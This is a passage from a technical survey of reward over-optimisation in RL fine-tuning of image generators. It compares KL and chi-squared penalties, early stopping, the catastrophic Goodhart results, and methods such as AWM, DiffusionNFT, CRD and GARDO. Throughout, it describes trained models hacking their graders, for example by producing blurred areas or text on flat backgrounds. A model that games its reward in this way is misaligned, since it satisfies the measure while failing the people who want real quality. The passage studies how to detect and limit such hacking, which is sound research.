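DDPO, which had no penalty, ended up making similar images whichever animal the prompt named. PRDP with a beta of 0.1 did the same, and reached a higher aesthetic score than DDPO. Both held-out scores improved as beta increased. At a beta of 10, the images again showed the animals named in the prompts, and the aesthetic score was still well above the original model's.

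Regression does not by itself resist hacking. All the PRDP runs used the same regression loss, and with a weak penalty PRDP exploited the predictor more effectively than the policy gradient did. Deng and colleagues did not run DDPO with a matching penalty, although DPOK had already shown how to add one. Their comparison of DDPO with PRDP at beta 10 therefore changes both the loss and the penalty, and a policy gradient with a penalty might have kept the images just as faithful to the prompt.

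A beta of 10 is less extreme than it looks next to the 0.00003 of PRDP's main runs, because aesthetic scores can differ by whole points where HPSv2 scores differ by hundredths. The published code also averages the log-ratio over 50 denoising steps, so if this experiment used that code, a beta of 10 corresponds to 0.2 for the whole trajectory. Training should then raise an image's probability about 150-fold relative to an image that scores one point lower, which a generator can plausibly achieve. With a beta of 0.1, the factor would be about 10^217, so the target would not restrain the generator in practice.

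### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

In a noisy sampler, the generator and the original model add the same amount of noise at each step and differ only in the mean. The divergence for one step is then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With means of 0.8 and 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.18. Its slope is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, so a beta of 0.04 pulls the mean back with a strength of 0.048. In the earlier policy-gradient example, the scores pushed the same mean up with a strength of 0.48, ten times as much. The pull grows as the mean moves further from the original, and the mean settles where the pull balances the push from the scores.

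GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty, so its beta is on a different scale from the one in the three-image example. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a beta of 0.04 acts like 0.004 on the raw scores. The closer together a group's scores are, the weaker the penalty is relative to them.

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on three rewards, using a beta of 0.04 for GenEval and text recognition and 0.01 for PickScore. The last four columns give held-out scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts.

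| Reward | Penalty | Reward reached | Aesthetic | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text recognition | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text recognition | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
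| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

This is better evidence for the penalty than PRDP's experiment, because only the penalty changes between the runs. On GenEval, the penalty prevented most of the damage without lowering the reward. The ImageReward score rose above the original model's, though the aesthetic score still fell slightly.

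With PickScore as the reward, image quality held up even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between PickScore and the held-out graders. But removing the penalty reduced variety, which none of these columns measures. The pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly the same image. The penalty prevented this, although they still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

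The penalty probably worked so well on GenEval and text recognition because most of the damage earned no reward. A blurred background does not help a program read a sign, so a generator can keep the original model's backgrounds without losing reward. In the three-image example, the fault itself earns a high score, and a penalty strong enough to suppress it also suppresses good images.

### Stopping early instead

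Stopping training early also keeps the generator near the original model, and it is simpler. In the gold-reward experiments on language models, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no advantage over early stopping, and they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs. PPO's built-in limit on how far the generator moves from its recent versions seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they do not know why.

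Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for images. With the penalty, training took longer but reached the same reward and produced better images. The final scores alone are not conclusive, because the run without a penalty may have reached a reward of 0.95 well before it ended, when its images may have been less damaged. A stricter test would compare the two runs when each first reached that score.

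The two findings may both be right. A penalty can remove damage that earns no reward and keep the gains, while stopping early loses some of the gains along with the damage. The penalty helps less if the damage is what earns the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that Gao's penalised models earned more proxy reward but the same gold reward at the same divergence, so they must have learned something different from the models whose training was stopped early.

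Stopping early also requires a signal for when to stop. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which the true reward is the grader's score minus a penalty that grows steadily during training. The true reward peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the grader's score keeps rising. A stopping rule halted training at step 9.2 on average when it used noisy measurements of the true reward, and at step 19.0 when it used the grader's score. The delay lowered the final true reward only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.547, because the grader's score levels off soon after the true reward peaks. If the score had kept climbing, the rule would have stopped much later.

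*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a more cautious rule that can guarantee optimization stops before the decline. In simulated environments, the rule prevented the decline every time, but it usually stopped optimization too soon, losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

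### Heavy-tailed errors

In the three-image example, a large enough beta keeps exploitation rare. But in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that for some graders even a tiny KL divergence allows unlimited exploitation. They write the grader's score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

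Their first theorem applies when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some distribution has a higher average and stays within the limit. To prove this, they choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a constant c.

For example, suppose the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, which gives an average score of 1.5, and let c be 10:

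- With t = 1,000, the probability of a score above t rises from one in a billion to 1%. The average score rises to about 16.5, and the KL divergence is about 0.15.
- With t = 1,000,000, the probability rises to only one in 100,000. The average score is again about 16.5, but the divergence has fallen to about 0.0003.

Extreme scores are so large that the generator needs to get them only very rarely. If the probability of scoring above t were exp(−t) instead, the same change at t = 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 10.

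A second theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero means that average quality has hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They extend the result to language models whose score depends only on the finished text. They also show that the problem can occur without a KL penalty. If a developer keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, average quality returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

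#### When the penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as beta approaches zero. This happens because exp(U/beta) equals exp(X/beta) times exp(V/beta), so the tilt favours high quality just as strongly as it would without the error. Their definition of a light tail is slightly too broad for this theorem, because it includes exponential tails, for which the tilt has no finite normaliser once beta is small enough. Normal distributions do not have this problem.

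Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the three-image example, every score is bounded, which rules out heavy tails, but the overrated images are the worst, so the grader's error depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall.

Optimizing against a grader can fail even when its errors average zero at every level of quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 but none elsewhere. The highest scores then go to mediocre outputs that the grader happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of these outputs tends to 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, since outputs with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given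 high score, but quality still stops improving.

#### Tests on reward models

To see whether real graders produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's distribution for random tokens was ambiguous.

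Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so the scores may have heavier tails than the search found.

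The theorem proves that harmful generators exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow when beta is fixed. They see more danger when trainers cap the divergence or keep adjusting beta to hold the divergence at a target. The theorem cannot apply literally to many image graders, because scores such as GenEval's and text-recognition accuracy never exceed 1. A generator can still exploit a bounded score, as in the three-image example.

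### Other measures of distance

Since a KL penalty charges so little for making a very rare output common, some researchers propose other divergences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i\frac{p_i^2}{q_i}-1$$

A generator that always makes the one-in-a-million image has a chi-squared divergence of about a million from the original model, compared with a KL divergence of 13.8. The best generator under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each original probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score and never goes below zero. In the three-image example, a beta of 0.01 gives more than 99.9% good images and 0.015% exploiting ones. With the KL penalty, no beta gives more than about 52% good images. The chi-squared penalty has this advantage only when the exploit starts out much rarer than the good images.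 If the two were equally common in the original model, exploiting images would become more common than good ones under either penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the grader's score minus such a penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A short derivation explains why chi-squared appears. Rescale the grader's score u and the true quality v to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the original model, and let ρ be their correlation, which must be positive. The score is then ρv plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with v. Moving from the original model q to a generator p can raise the average error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

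$$\mathbb{E}_p[v]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[u]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)}\Big)$$

The penalty can be weaker when the grader's scores correlate more closely with people's scores on the original model's images. Without a penalty, even a correlation as high as the 0.999 in the three-image example does not rule out reward hacking.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than only their choices within a situation. They tested this method in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and language-model training. The method led to higher true reward in all four, and chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. They did not test an image generator.

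*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) responds to Kwa and colleagues with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. Under this penalty, the best generator's probabilities grow as a power of the reward, up to a cutoff, instead of exponentially. The average score is then bounded for a fixed divergence, provided the reward's tail is "sub-Weibull", which allows tails heavier than an exponential but not power laws such as the 1/t³ above. The theorem bounds only the grader's score, so it does not show that true quality improves.

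Another objection to penalising distance from the original model, however it is measured, is that distance may not indicate whether the grader is still accurate. A generator can move far and still produce outputs that resemble the grader's training data, or move a little and stop producing them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) therefore directly models the region where the grader is accurate. In its language experiments, this method avoided over-optimisation even at large KL divergences, while a KL penalty failed at smaller ones.

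### What the penalty costs

The penalty slows learning, and if beta is too large, the reward stops growing. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that above some strength the penalty dominates the later stages of language-model training, and that a strength of 0.5 could make training collapse. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust the strength according to the reward, aiming to learn quickly at first and limit exploitation later.

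The penalty also discourages exploration. Raising an output from 1% to 99% of a prompt's images multiplies its odds by about 9,800, which under a KL penalty requires a score advantage of about 9.2 times beta. With the beta of 0.3 that suited the three-image example, the required advantage is almost 3 points. A good image there scores only 1 point above an ordinary one, so almost two thirds of the images remain ordinary at the safest useful setting.

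The penalty discourages correcting the original model's mistakes as much as it discourages any other change. In DPOK's "Four roses" experiment, it worked against the change from whiskey to flowers. A generator with many such mistakes has to move far from the original model to correct them, and the penalty grows with that distance if the reference is fixed. Some newer methods therefore update the reference during training, which lowers the penalty for large improvements but weakens the limit on total drift.

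## Training on re-noised images and the drift of a moving reference

Moving references are common in a family of methods from 2025 that made fine-tuning image generators much faster. Flow-GRPO and related methods store and train on every step of a noisy sampling run. The newer methods keep only the finished image, add fresh noise to it and train the generator on the result, weighted according to the image's score.

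### Denoising errors in place of trajectories

Developers pretrain flow models in much the same way, using collected images instead of generated ones. They mix a clean image x_0 with Gaussian noise ε at a noise level t between 0 and 1:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The network takes x_t and the prompt and predicts a velocity v. The training target for v is u = ε − x_0, and the denoising error is the squared distance between v and u.

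A generator that is likely to make an image also tends to have a low denoising error on noisy copies of it. With a weight of (1 − t)/t on each noise level, the average error gives an upper bound on the image's negative log-probability, apart from a constant. The difference between two models' errors therefore estimates the log-ratio of the finished image, which trajectory methods cannot compute:

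$$s(x_0)\approx\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\big(\lVert v_{\text{ref}}-u\rVert^2-\lVert v_\theta-u\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

In a one-dimensional example, the image is 1.0, the noise is 0.2 and t = 0.5, so the mixture is 0.6 and the target velocity is −0.8. If the reference predicts −0.5 and the generator predicts −0.7, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01. The weight at this noise level is 1, so the estimated log-ratio is the difference between these errors, 0.08. By this estimate, the generator makes the image about 8% more probable than the reference does.

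A single draw of noise is unreliable, so *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025; a different team from DanceGRPO's) averages six draws per image. More draws do not remove all the error, because the difference between two bounds need not equal the difference between the quantities they bound. Trainers also tend to replace the exact weight with a simpler one. Zhu and colleagues set it to 1, and Xue and colleagues found that 1 or t worked better than (1 − t)/t. The resulting estimate is a rough guide to how far the generator has moved, and a given beta doesn't have the same strength here as in Flow-GRPO.

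These methods can use any sampler, including the fast deterministic ones that Flow-GRPO cannot use. The training noise levels also need not match the sampling steps, so a trainer can generate an image in 20 steps and train on only four noise levels.

Many of these methods also save time by omitting classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the network computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. This roughly doubles the computation but greatly improves the images. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ran without guidance, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.24, its text-recognition accuracy from 0.59 to 0.12, and its ImageReward score from 0.85 to −0.58. A generator that trains without guidance therefore starts with scores far below those that most published tables list for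 the "original model".

### Advantage Weighted Matching

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) multiplies each image's denoising error by the image's advantage and minimises the result. Training therefore reduces the error on above-average images, which makes them more probable, and increases it on below-average ones. This is a policy gradient that uses the denoising error in place of the trajectory's log-probability.

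Xue and colleagues also explain why trajectory methods learn slowly. They prove that, apart from discretisation error, raising the likelihood of a DDPO step has the same optimum as a form of denoising training in which the target is the slightly less noisy image at the next step, not the clean one. Both targets are correct on average, but the noisy target has extra variance. For noise level t and a next step at level s, the extra variance for each pixel value is

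$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}$$

At t = 0.5, a step down to 0.4 adds 3.2 to the variance, and a smaller step down to 0.45 adds 8.1. With a clean target, s is zero and the extra variance disappears. Small generators pretrained on two standard image collections produced consistently worse images with the noisy target than with the clean one, for the same amount of training.

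On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 in about a sixteenth of the computing time and later reached 0.985. It reached a text accuracy of 0.92 in 22 processor-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 416 to reach 0.89. The largest speedup was on PickScore, where AWM took 28 processor-hours and Flow-GRPO took 956. On FLUX, AWM was about seven to eight times faster. These comparisons measure the time to reach a given reward, so a method that found an exploit sooner would also look faster.

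The AWM objective includes a KL penalty, estimated from the squared distance between the generator's and the reference's velocities. Xue and colleagues describe the reference as a frozen model, usually the pretrained one, that prevents reward hacking. In their experiments, however, the reference is a moving average of the generator's weights. Late in training, this average trails the generator by no more than a few updates, so the penalty discourages sudden changes but sets no fixed limit on how far the generator can move from the pretrained model.

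### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT avoids estimating a log-ratio at all. It subtracts the group average from each score and rescales the result to a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It treats r as the probability that the image is a good example. Let v_old be the prediction of the model that generated the images. DiffusionNFT then forms two predictions from the same network:

$$v^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta$$

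When the generator moves away from the old model in one direction, v⁺ moves the same way and v⁻ moves the opposite way. The loss gives good images to the first and bad images to the second:

$$r\,\lVert v^+-u\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^--u\rVert^2$$

Suppose the old model predicts −0.5, the target is −0.8 and beta is 1. For a good image with r = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the generator predicts −0.68, which is closer to the target. For a bad image with r = 0.2, the best prediction is −0.32, which is further away. For an average image, the best prediction stays at −0.5.

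Expanding the squares shows how this relates to the other methods:

$$\beta^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\rVert^2-2\beta(2r-1)\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\cdot(u-v_{\text{old}})+\text{constant}$$

The first term penalizes distance from the old model, in the same form as AWM's KL penalty. The second is an advantage-weighted update, since 2r − 1 is positive for good images and negative for bad ones. So DiffusionNFT has a finite target for every image, as reward-difference regression does, but it measures the target from the old model, which changes during training.

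After each batch, the old model's weights become a mixture of their previous values and the generator's:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With η = 0, the old model is a copy of the generator, and Zheng and colleagues found that training progressed quickly at first and then became unstable. With η = 0.9, training was stable but slow. They settled on a small η that grows during training. The published algorithm has no separate penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Without the part of the loss for bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once.

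DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the loss to generators that predict an average velocity instead of the velocity at one noise level.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained one generator on five graders: GenEval, text recognition, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1. The trained generator beat the original with guidance on all three held-out scores, with ImageReward rising from 0.85 to 1.49 and the aesthetic score from 5.36 to 6.01. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about training on a single narrow grader, and the held-out graders reward many of the same qualities as PickScore and HPSv2.1.

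### How the tilt accumulates

The optimal solution under a KL penalty towards a fixed reference is the reference distribution tilted by exp(r/β). Zhu and colleagues argue that DiffusionNFT with a fixed old model has the same kind of target, with β/2 in place of β. Their argument holds exactly only for images without noise. At higher noise levels, DiffusionNFT uses the exponential of an average reward, whereas a true tilt uses the average of an exponential. The two nearly agree when the tilt is small.

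Now suppose that the reference moves, as it does in REBEL. If every round reaches the best generator for its reference, each one applies the same tilt again, so after K rounds

$$p_K(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}$$

After K rounds with a moving reference, the generator is the same as one trained against a fixed reference with beta divided by K. Suppose beta is 1 and two images have rewards that differ by 0.5. One round multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring image relative to the other by 1.65, and twenty rounds multiply it by about 22,000. As K grows, the generator comes to make only the highest-scoring images, even if the grader has scored them too high.

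The three-image example from the previous section illustrates how soon this becomes harmful. With a beta of 1, 0.002% of images exploit the grader after one round. Five rounds are equivalent to a single round with a beta of 0.2, and 45% of images then exploit the grader. After ten rounds, more than 99.9% do. No single round looks dangerous, because the penalty compares each generator only with the one before it.

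Real training doesn't reach the optimum in every round, and averaging the weights makes the reference lag behind, so the tilt grows more slowly than this. It still has no upper limit unless something else stops its growth.

A second penalty towards the pretrained model does impose a limit. Zhu and colleagues do not derive it, but the calculation is short. Let β_0 be the strength of the fixed penalty, and write the generator after k rounds as the pretrained model tilted by exp(a_k r). The best generator in the next round then has

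$$a_{k+1}=\frac{\beta a_k+1}{\beta+\beta_0}$$

This approaches 1/β_0 for any β. With β = 1 and β_0 = 0.1, the same reward gap of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring image about 71 times as probable after twenty rounds and never more than 148 times. The fixed penalty therefore determines the final distribution, and the moving reference affects only how quickly training approaches it. A larger β_0 limits exploitation of the grader but also limits how much the generator can learn from it.

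### Centered Reward Distillation

Zhu and colleagues combine a fixed penalty of this kind with reward-difference regression. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), estimates each image's log-ratio from denoising errors and multiplies it by beta to get an implied reward. It then subtracts a group average from both the implied and the actual rewards, which removes the unknown normaliser, and minimises the squared difference:

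$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\big(r_i-\bar r\big)-\big(\beta s_i-\beta\bar s\big)\Big]^2$$

Here K is the number of images in the group. The bars stand for weighted averages, and different weights give the losses of several earlier methods. With two images and all the weight on the better one, that image contributes nothing to the loss, which becomes half the pairwise squared error used in PRDP and REBEL. Equal weights give the loss in GVPO. Varying the weights made little difference in tests, so the remaining experiments use equal weights. CRD's practical contribution is therefore mainly how it estimates the log-ratio and controls drift.

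#### Three remedies for drift

The first remedy is to sample from a model separate from the reference. DiffusionNFT uses one old model for both. If that model follows the generator closely, the images stay up to date, but the log-ratios shrink towards zero and training becomes unstable. With log-ratios near zero, the regression behaves as it does at its first update, which is a policy gradient with no penalty. CRD therefore keeps two moving averages, one for sampling and one as the reference, and updates the reference more slowly.

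The second is a fixed anchor, a penalty on the squared distance between the generator's velocity and that of the pretrained model with guidance. Although the generator runs without guidance, anchoring it to the unguided pretrained model would pull it towards poor images. Even without a reward, the guided penalty would train the generator to imitate the guided model in a single pass through the network.

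The third is to multiply the strength of the anchor by the image's raw score, which lies between 0 and 1. The anchor is only a tenth of its full strength for an image that scores 0.1, so training can correct that image quickly, and it reaches full strength at a score of 1. The rationale is that late exploits have high scores, but good images do too, and the anchor holds them back just as much.

#### Results

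The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text recognition and on GenEval, with 24 images per prompt. Each run needed at most four Nvidia H100 processors and 36 hours. The held-out scores come from DrawBench prompts.

| Method | Text accuracy (reward) | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | GenEval (reward) | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, guided | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
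| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.282 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.274 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 0.203 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.235 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.283 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.278 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.253 |
| CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.284 |

DiffusionNFT reached a higher text-recognition reward than CRD (0.97 against 0.92) but a lower ImageReward score (−0.81 against 0.87). Zhu and colleagues interpret the negative scores of DiffusionNFT and unguided AWM as a sign of reward hacking. Their sample images somewhat support this, since DiffusionNFT tended to produce uniform backgrounds or blurred areas around the lettering.

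The gap looks worse than it is, however, because the original model in the table uses guidance and DiffusionNFT starts without it. Zheng and colleagues measured the unguided model before any training at −0.58 on ImageReward and 0.204 on HPSv2.1, and training on text lowered both scores only slightly. Most of the gap reflects quality that guidance normally supplies and that a text-recognition reward does not encourage. CRD learned it from the guided anchor.

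AWM with guidance also did slightly better than CRD on text recognition, on the reward and both held-out scores shown, though its pictures looked over-saturated. On GenEval, CRD had the best HPSv2.1 score and was the only method to raise the aesthetic score above the original model's, from 5.39 to 5.44. Flow-GRPO with its penalty did about as well as CRD overall but took much longer to train.

Zhu and colleagues ran the AWM and DiffusionNFT baselines themselves, with the same training budget as CRD. For both baselines, they report early checkpoints, where the hacking was less severe. This favours the baselines' held-out scores but may lower their rewards. Their GenEval scores are below the 0.98 or more that each method's inventors published. A comparison at equal reward would have been more informative.

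When the reward already covered appearance, by combining PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, DiffusionNFT had a higher held-out ImageReward score than CRD (1.46 compared with 1.35) and a higher aesthetic score (6.04 compared with 5.70). CRD had the higher CLIPScore.

#### What the ablations add

The most direct evidence on moving references comes from varying how fast CRD updates its reference. With fast updates, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and erratic. The images ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on text recognition but left out the scene. Slower updates prevented this.

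A weaker anchor also sped up learning, while a stronger one generally gave better-looking images. Adding the score-dependent anchor to DiffusionNFT led to fewer white backgrounds while keeping GenEval scores high. DiffusionNFT doesn't use CRD's regression, so the anchor can evidently reduce hacking without that regression.

### GARDO

He et al. published GARDO in December 2025, before CRD, and also aimed to make the penalty selective. They argue that an ordinary KL penalty slows learning on every image, although only images with misleading scores need it. GARDO adds three parts to an existing training method, such as Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT.

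#### A penalty for suspicious images only

GARDO scores each image with the training grader and two auxiliary graders, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. It converts each score into a win rate, the share of other images in the batch that score lower. GARDO defines an image's uncertainty as its win rate under the training grader minus its average win rate under the auxiliary graders.

For example, an image might beat 95% of the batch on text accuracy, 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward. The last two average 0.25, so its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image that beats 95% of the batch under all three graders has an uncertainty of zero, so this measure misses an exploit that works on all of them.

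At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. This share grows by a tenth when a batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the previous 20 rounds, and it shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them. The share stayed near 10% during training. CRD's anchor, by comparison, needs no auxiliary graders, but it cannot distinguish an exploit from a good image with the same score.

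#### A reference that jumps

GARDO argues that a fixed reference becomes less suitable as the generator improves. It replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and otherwise after 100 updates.

The tilt accumulates in GARDO too, and GARDO has no second penalty that pulls the generator towards the pretrained model. It resets the reference at least 20 times in a run of 2,000 updates. Immediately after a reset, the generator and the reference are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty can slow the drift towards suspicious images, but it cannot undo drift from before the last reset.

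#### A bonus for variety

The last part of GARDO uses DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, to convert every image in a group into a vector. An image's diversity score is the cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, and GARDO multiplies positive advantages by this score. If two good images are near copies, 0.05 apart, and a third is 0.4 away from both, the third gets eight times the weight for the same advantage. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it doesn't reward bad images for being unusual.

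He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward for varied images. But the distances are usually below 1, so multiplying by them shrinks all positive advantages, and those of near copies the most. Penalties for bad images therefore carry more relative weight.

#### Experiments

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 600 updates for text recognition and 2,000 for GenEval. GARDO's beta was 0.04. The run with a fixed penalty also skipped the usual division of advantages by their standard deviation.

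| Reward | Method | Reward reached | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Original model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text recognition | No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text recognition | Fixed penalty, beta 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text recognition | GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text recognition | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
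| GenEval | Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval | Fixed penalty, beta 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned about as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The fixed penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores but a much lower reward after the same number of updates. Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty has reached 0.95 on GenEval in longer runs, so GARDO's advantage is mainly speed.

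Some damage remained on GenEval, where HPSv3 ended at 9.27, compared with 9.70 for the original model. On text recognition, continuing from 600 to 1,400 updates raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60. A reference without a fixed anchor would be expected to allow this kind of slow drift.

He and colleagues also report aesthetic and ImageReward scores as unseen metrics, but the table omits them because training uses these two graders to select which images to penalize, so they are not fully held out. The diversity measure has a similar weakness because it uses the same DINOv3 vectors as the diversity term. HPSv3 and PickScore were not used in this training, and both improved when GARDO added the diversity term on GenEval.

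Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helped a little even without a penalty. On text recognition, it raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, which is consistent with the concern that this division magnifies meaningless score differences. The experiments never test the gated penalty and the jumping reference separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

With DiffusionNFT, training on GenEval without a penalty brought the reward to 0.94 in 400 updates but cut HPSv3 from 9.70 to 5.66. With a fixed penalty, HPSv3 was 11.51, but the reward was only 0.72. GARDO reached a reward of 0.95 and an HPSv3 of 12.17, but its diversity was 14.57, well below the original model's 21.84, so the diversity term did not prevent the images from becoming more alike.

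A counting test checked whether a looser penalty helps the generator learn things the original model cannot do. Generators trained on prompts for one to nine objects had to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% after training with a fixed beta of 0.04, 28% after training without a penalty and 38% after training with GARDO. For eleven objects, the success rate was only 18% with GARDO, against 15% without a penalty.

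He and colleagues also tried adding the two auxiliary graders to the reward, weighting each at 0.1 and text accuracy at 0.8. Text accuracy then rose much more slowly than with GARDO. They plot only text accuracy for this comparison, which doesn't show whether the slower run produced better images.

### Real images as an anchor

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge two problems in CRD. The pretrained model is an imperfect anchor, and if it almost never produces high-reward images, training has little to reinforce. A generator that learns only from its own images can also lose variety with every round. As possible remedies, they suggest mixing in ordinary training on real images or adding a KL penalty towards a real dataset, and they credit the second idea to Ye, Zheng and colleagues' 2025 work on data-regularised reinforcement learning.

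The effect of such a penalty depends on its direction. The usual KL penalty averages over the generator's outputs and requires the probability of each under the reference, which a collection of images cannot supply. The opposite direction averages over the data:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

Denoising errors bound the negative log-probability, so in practice this penalty means keeping the pretraining loss on real images during reward training, as ReFL does.

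This direction protects variety well. Suppose half the real images for a prompt are photographs and half are paintings. If the generator makes paintings only 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61, and at 0.01% it is 3.91. It keeps growing as paintings disappear, whereas the divergence in the usual direction never exceeds 0.69 here.

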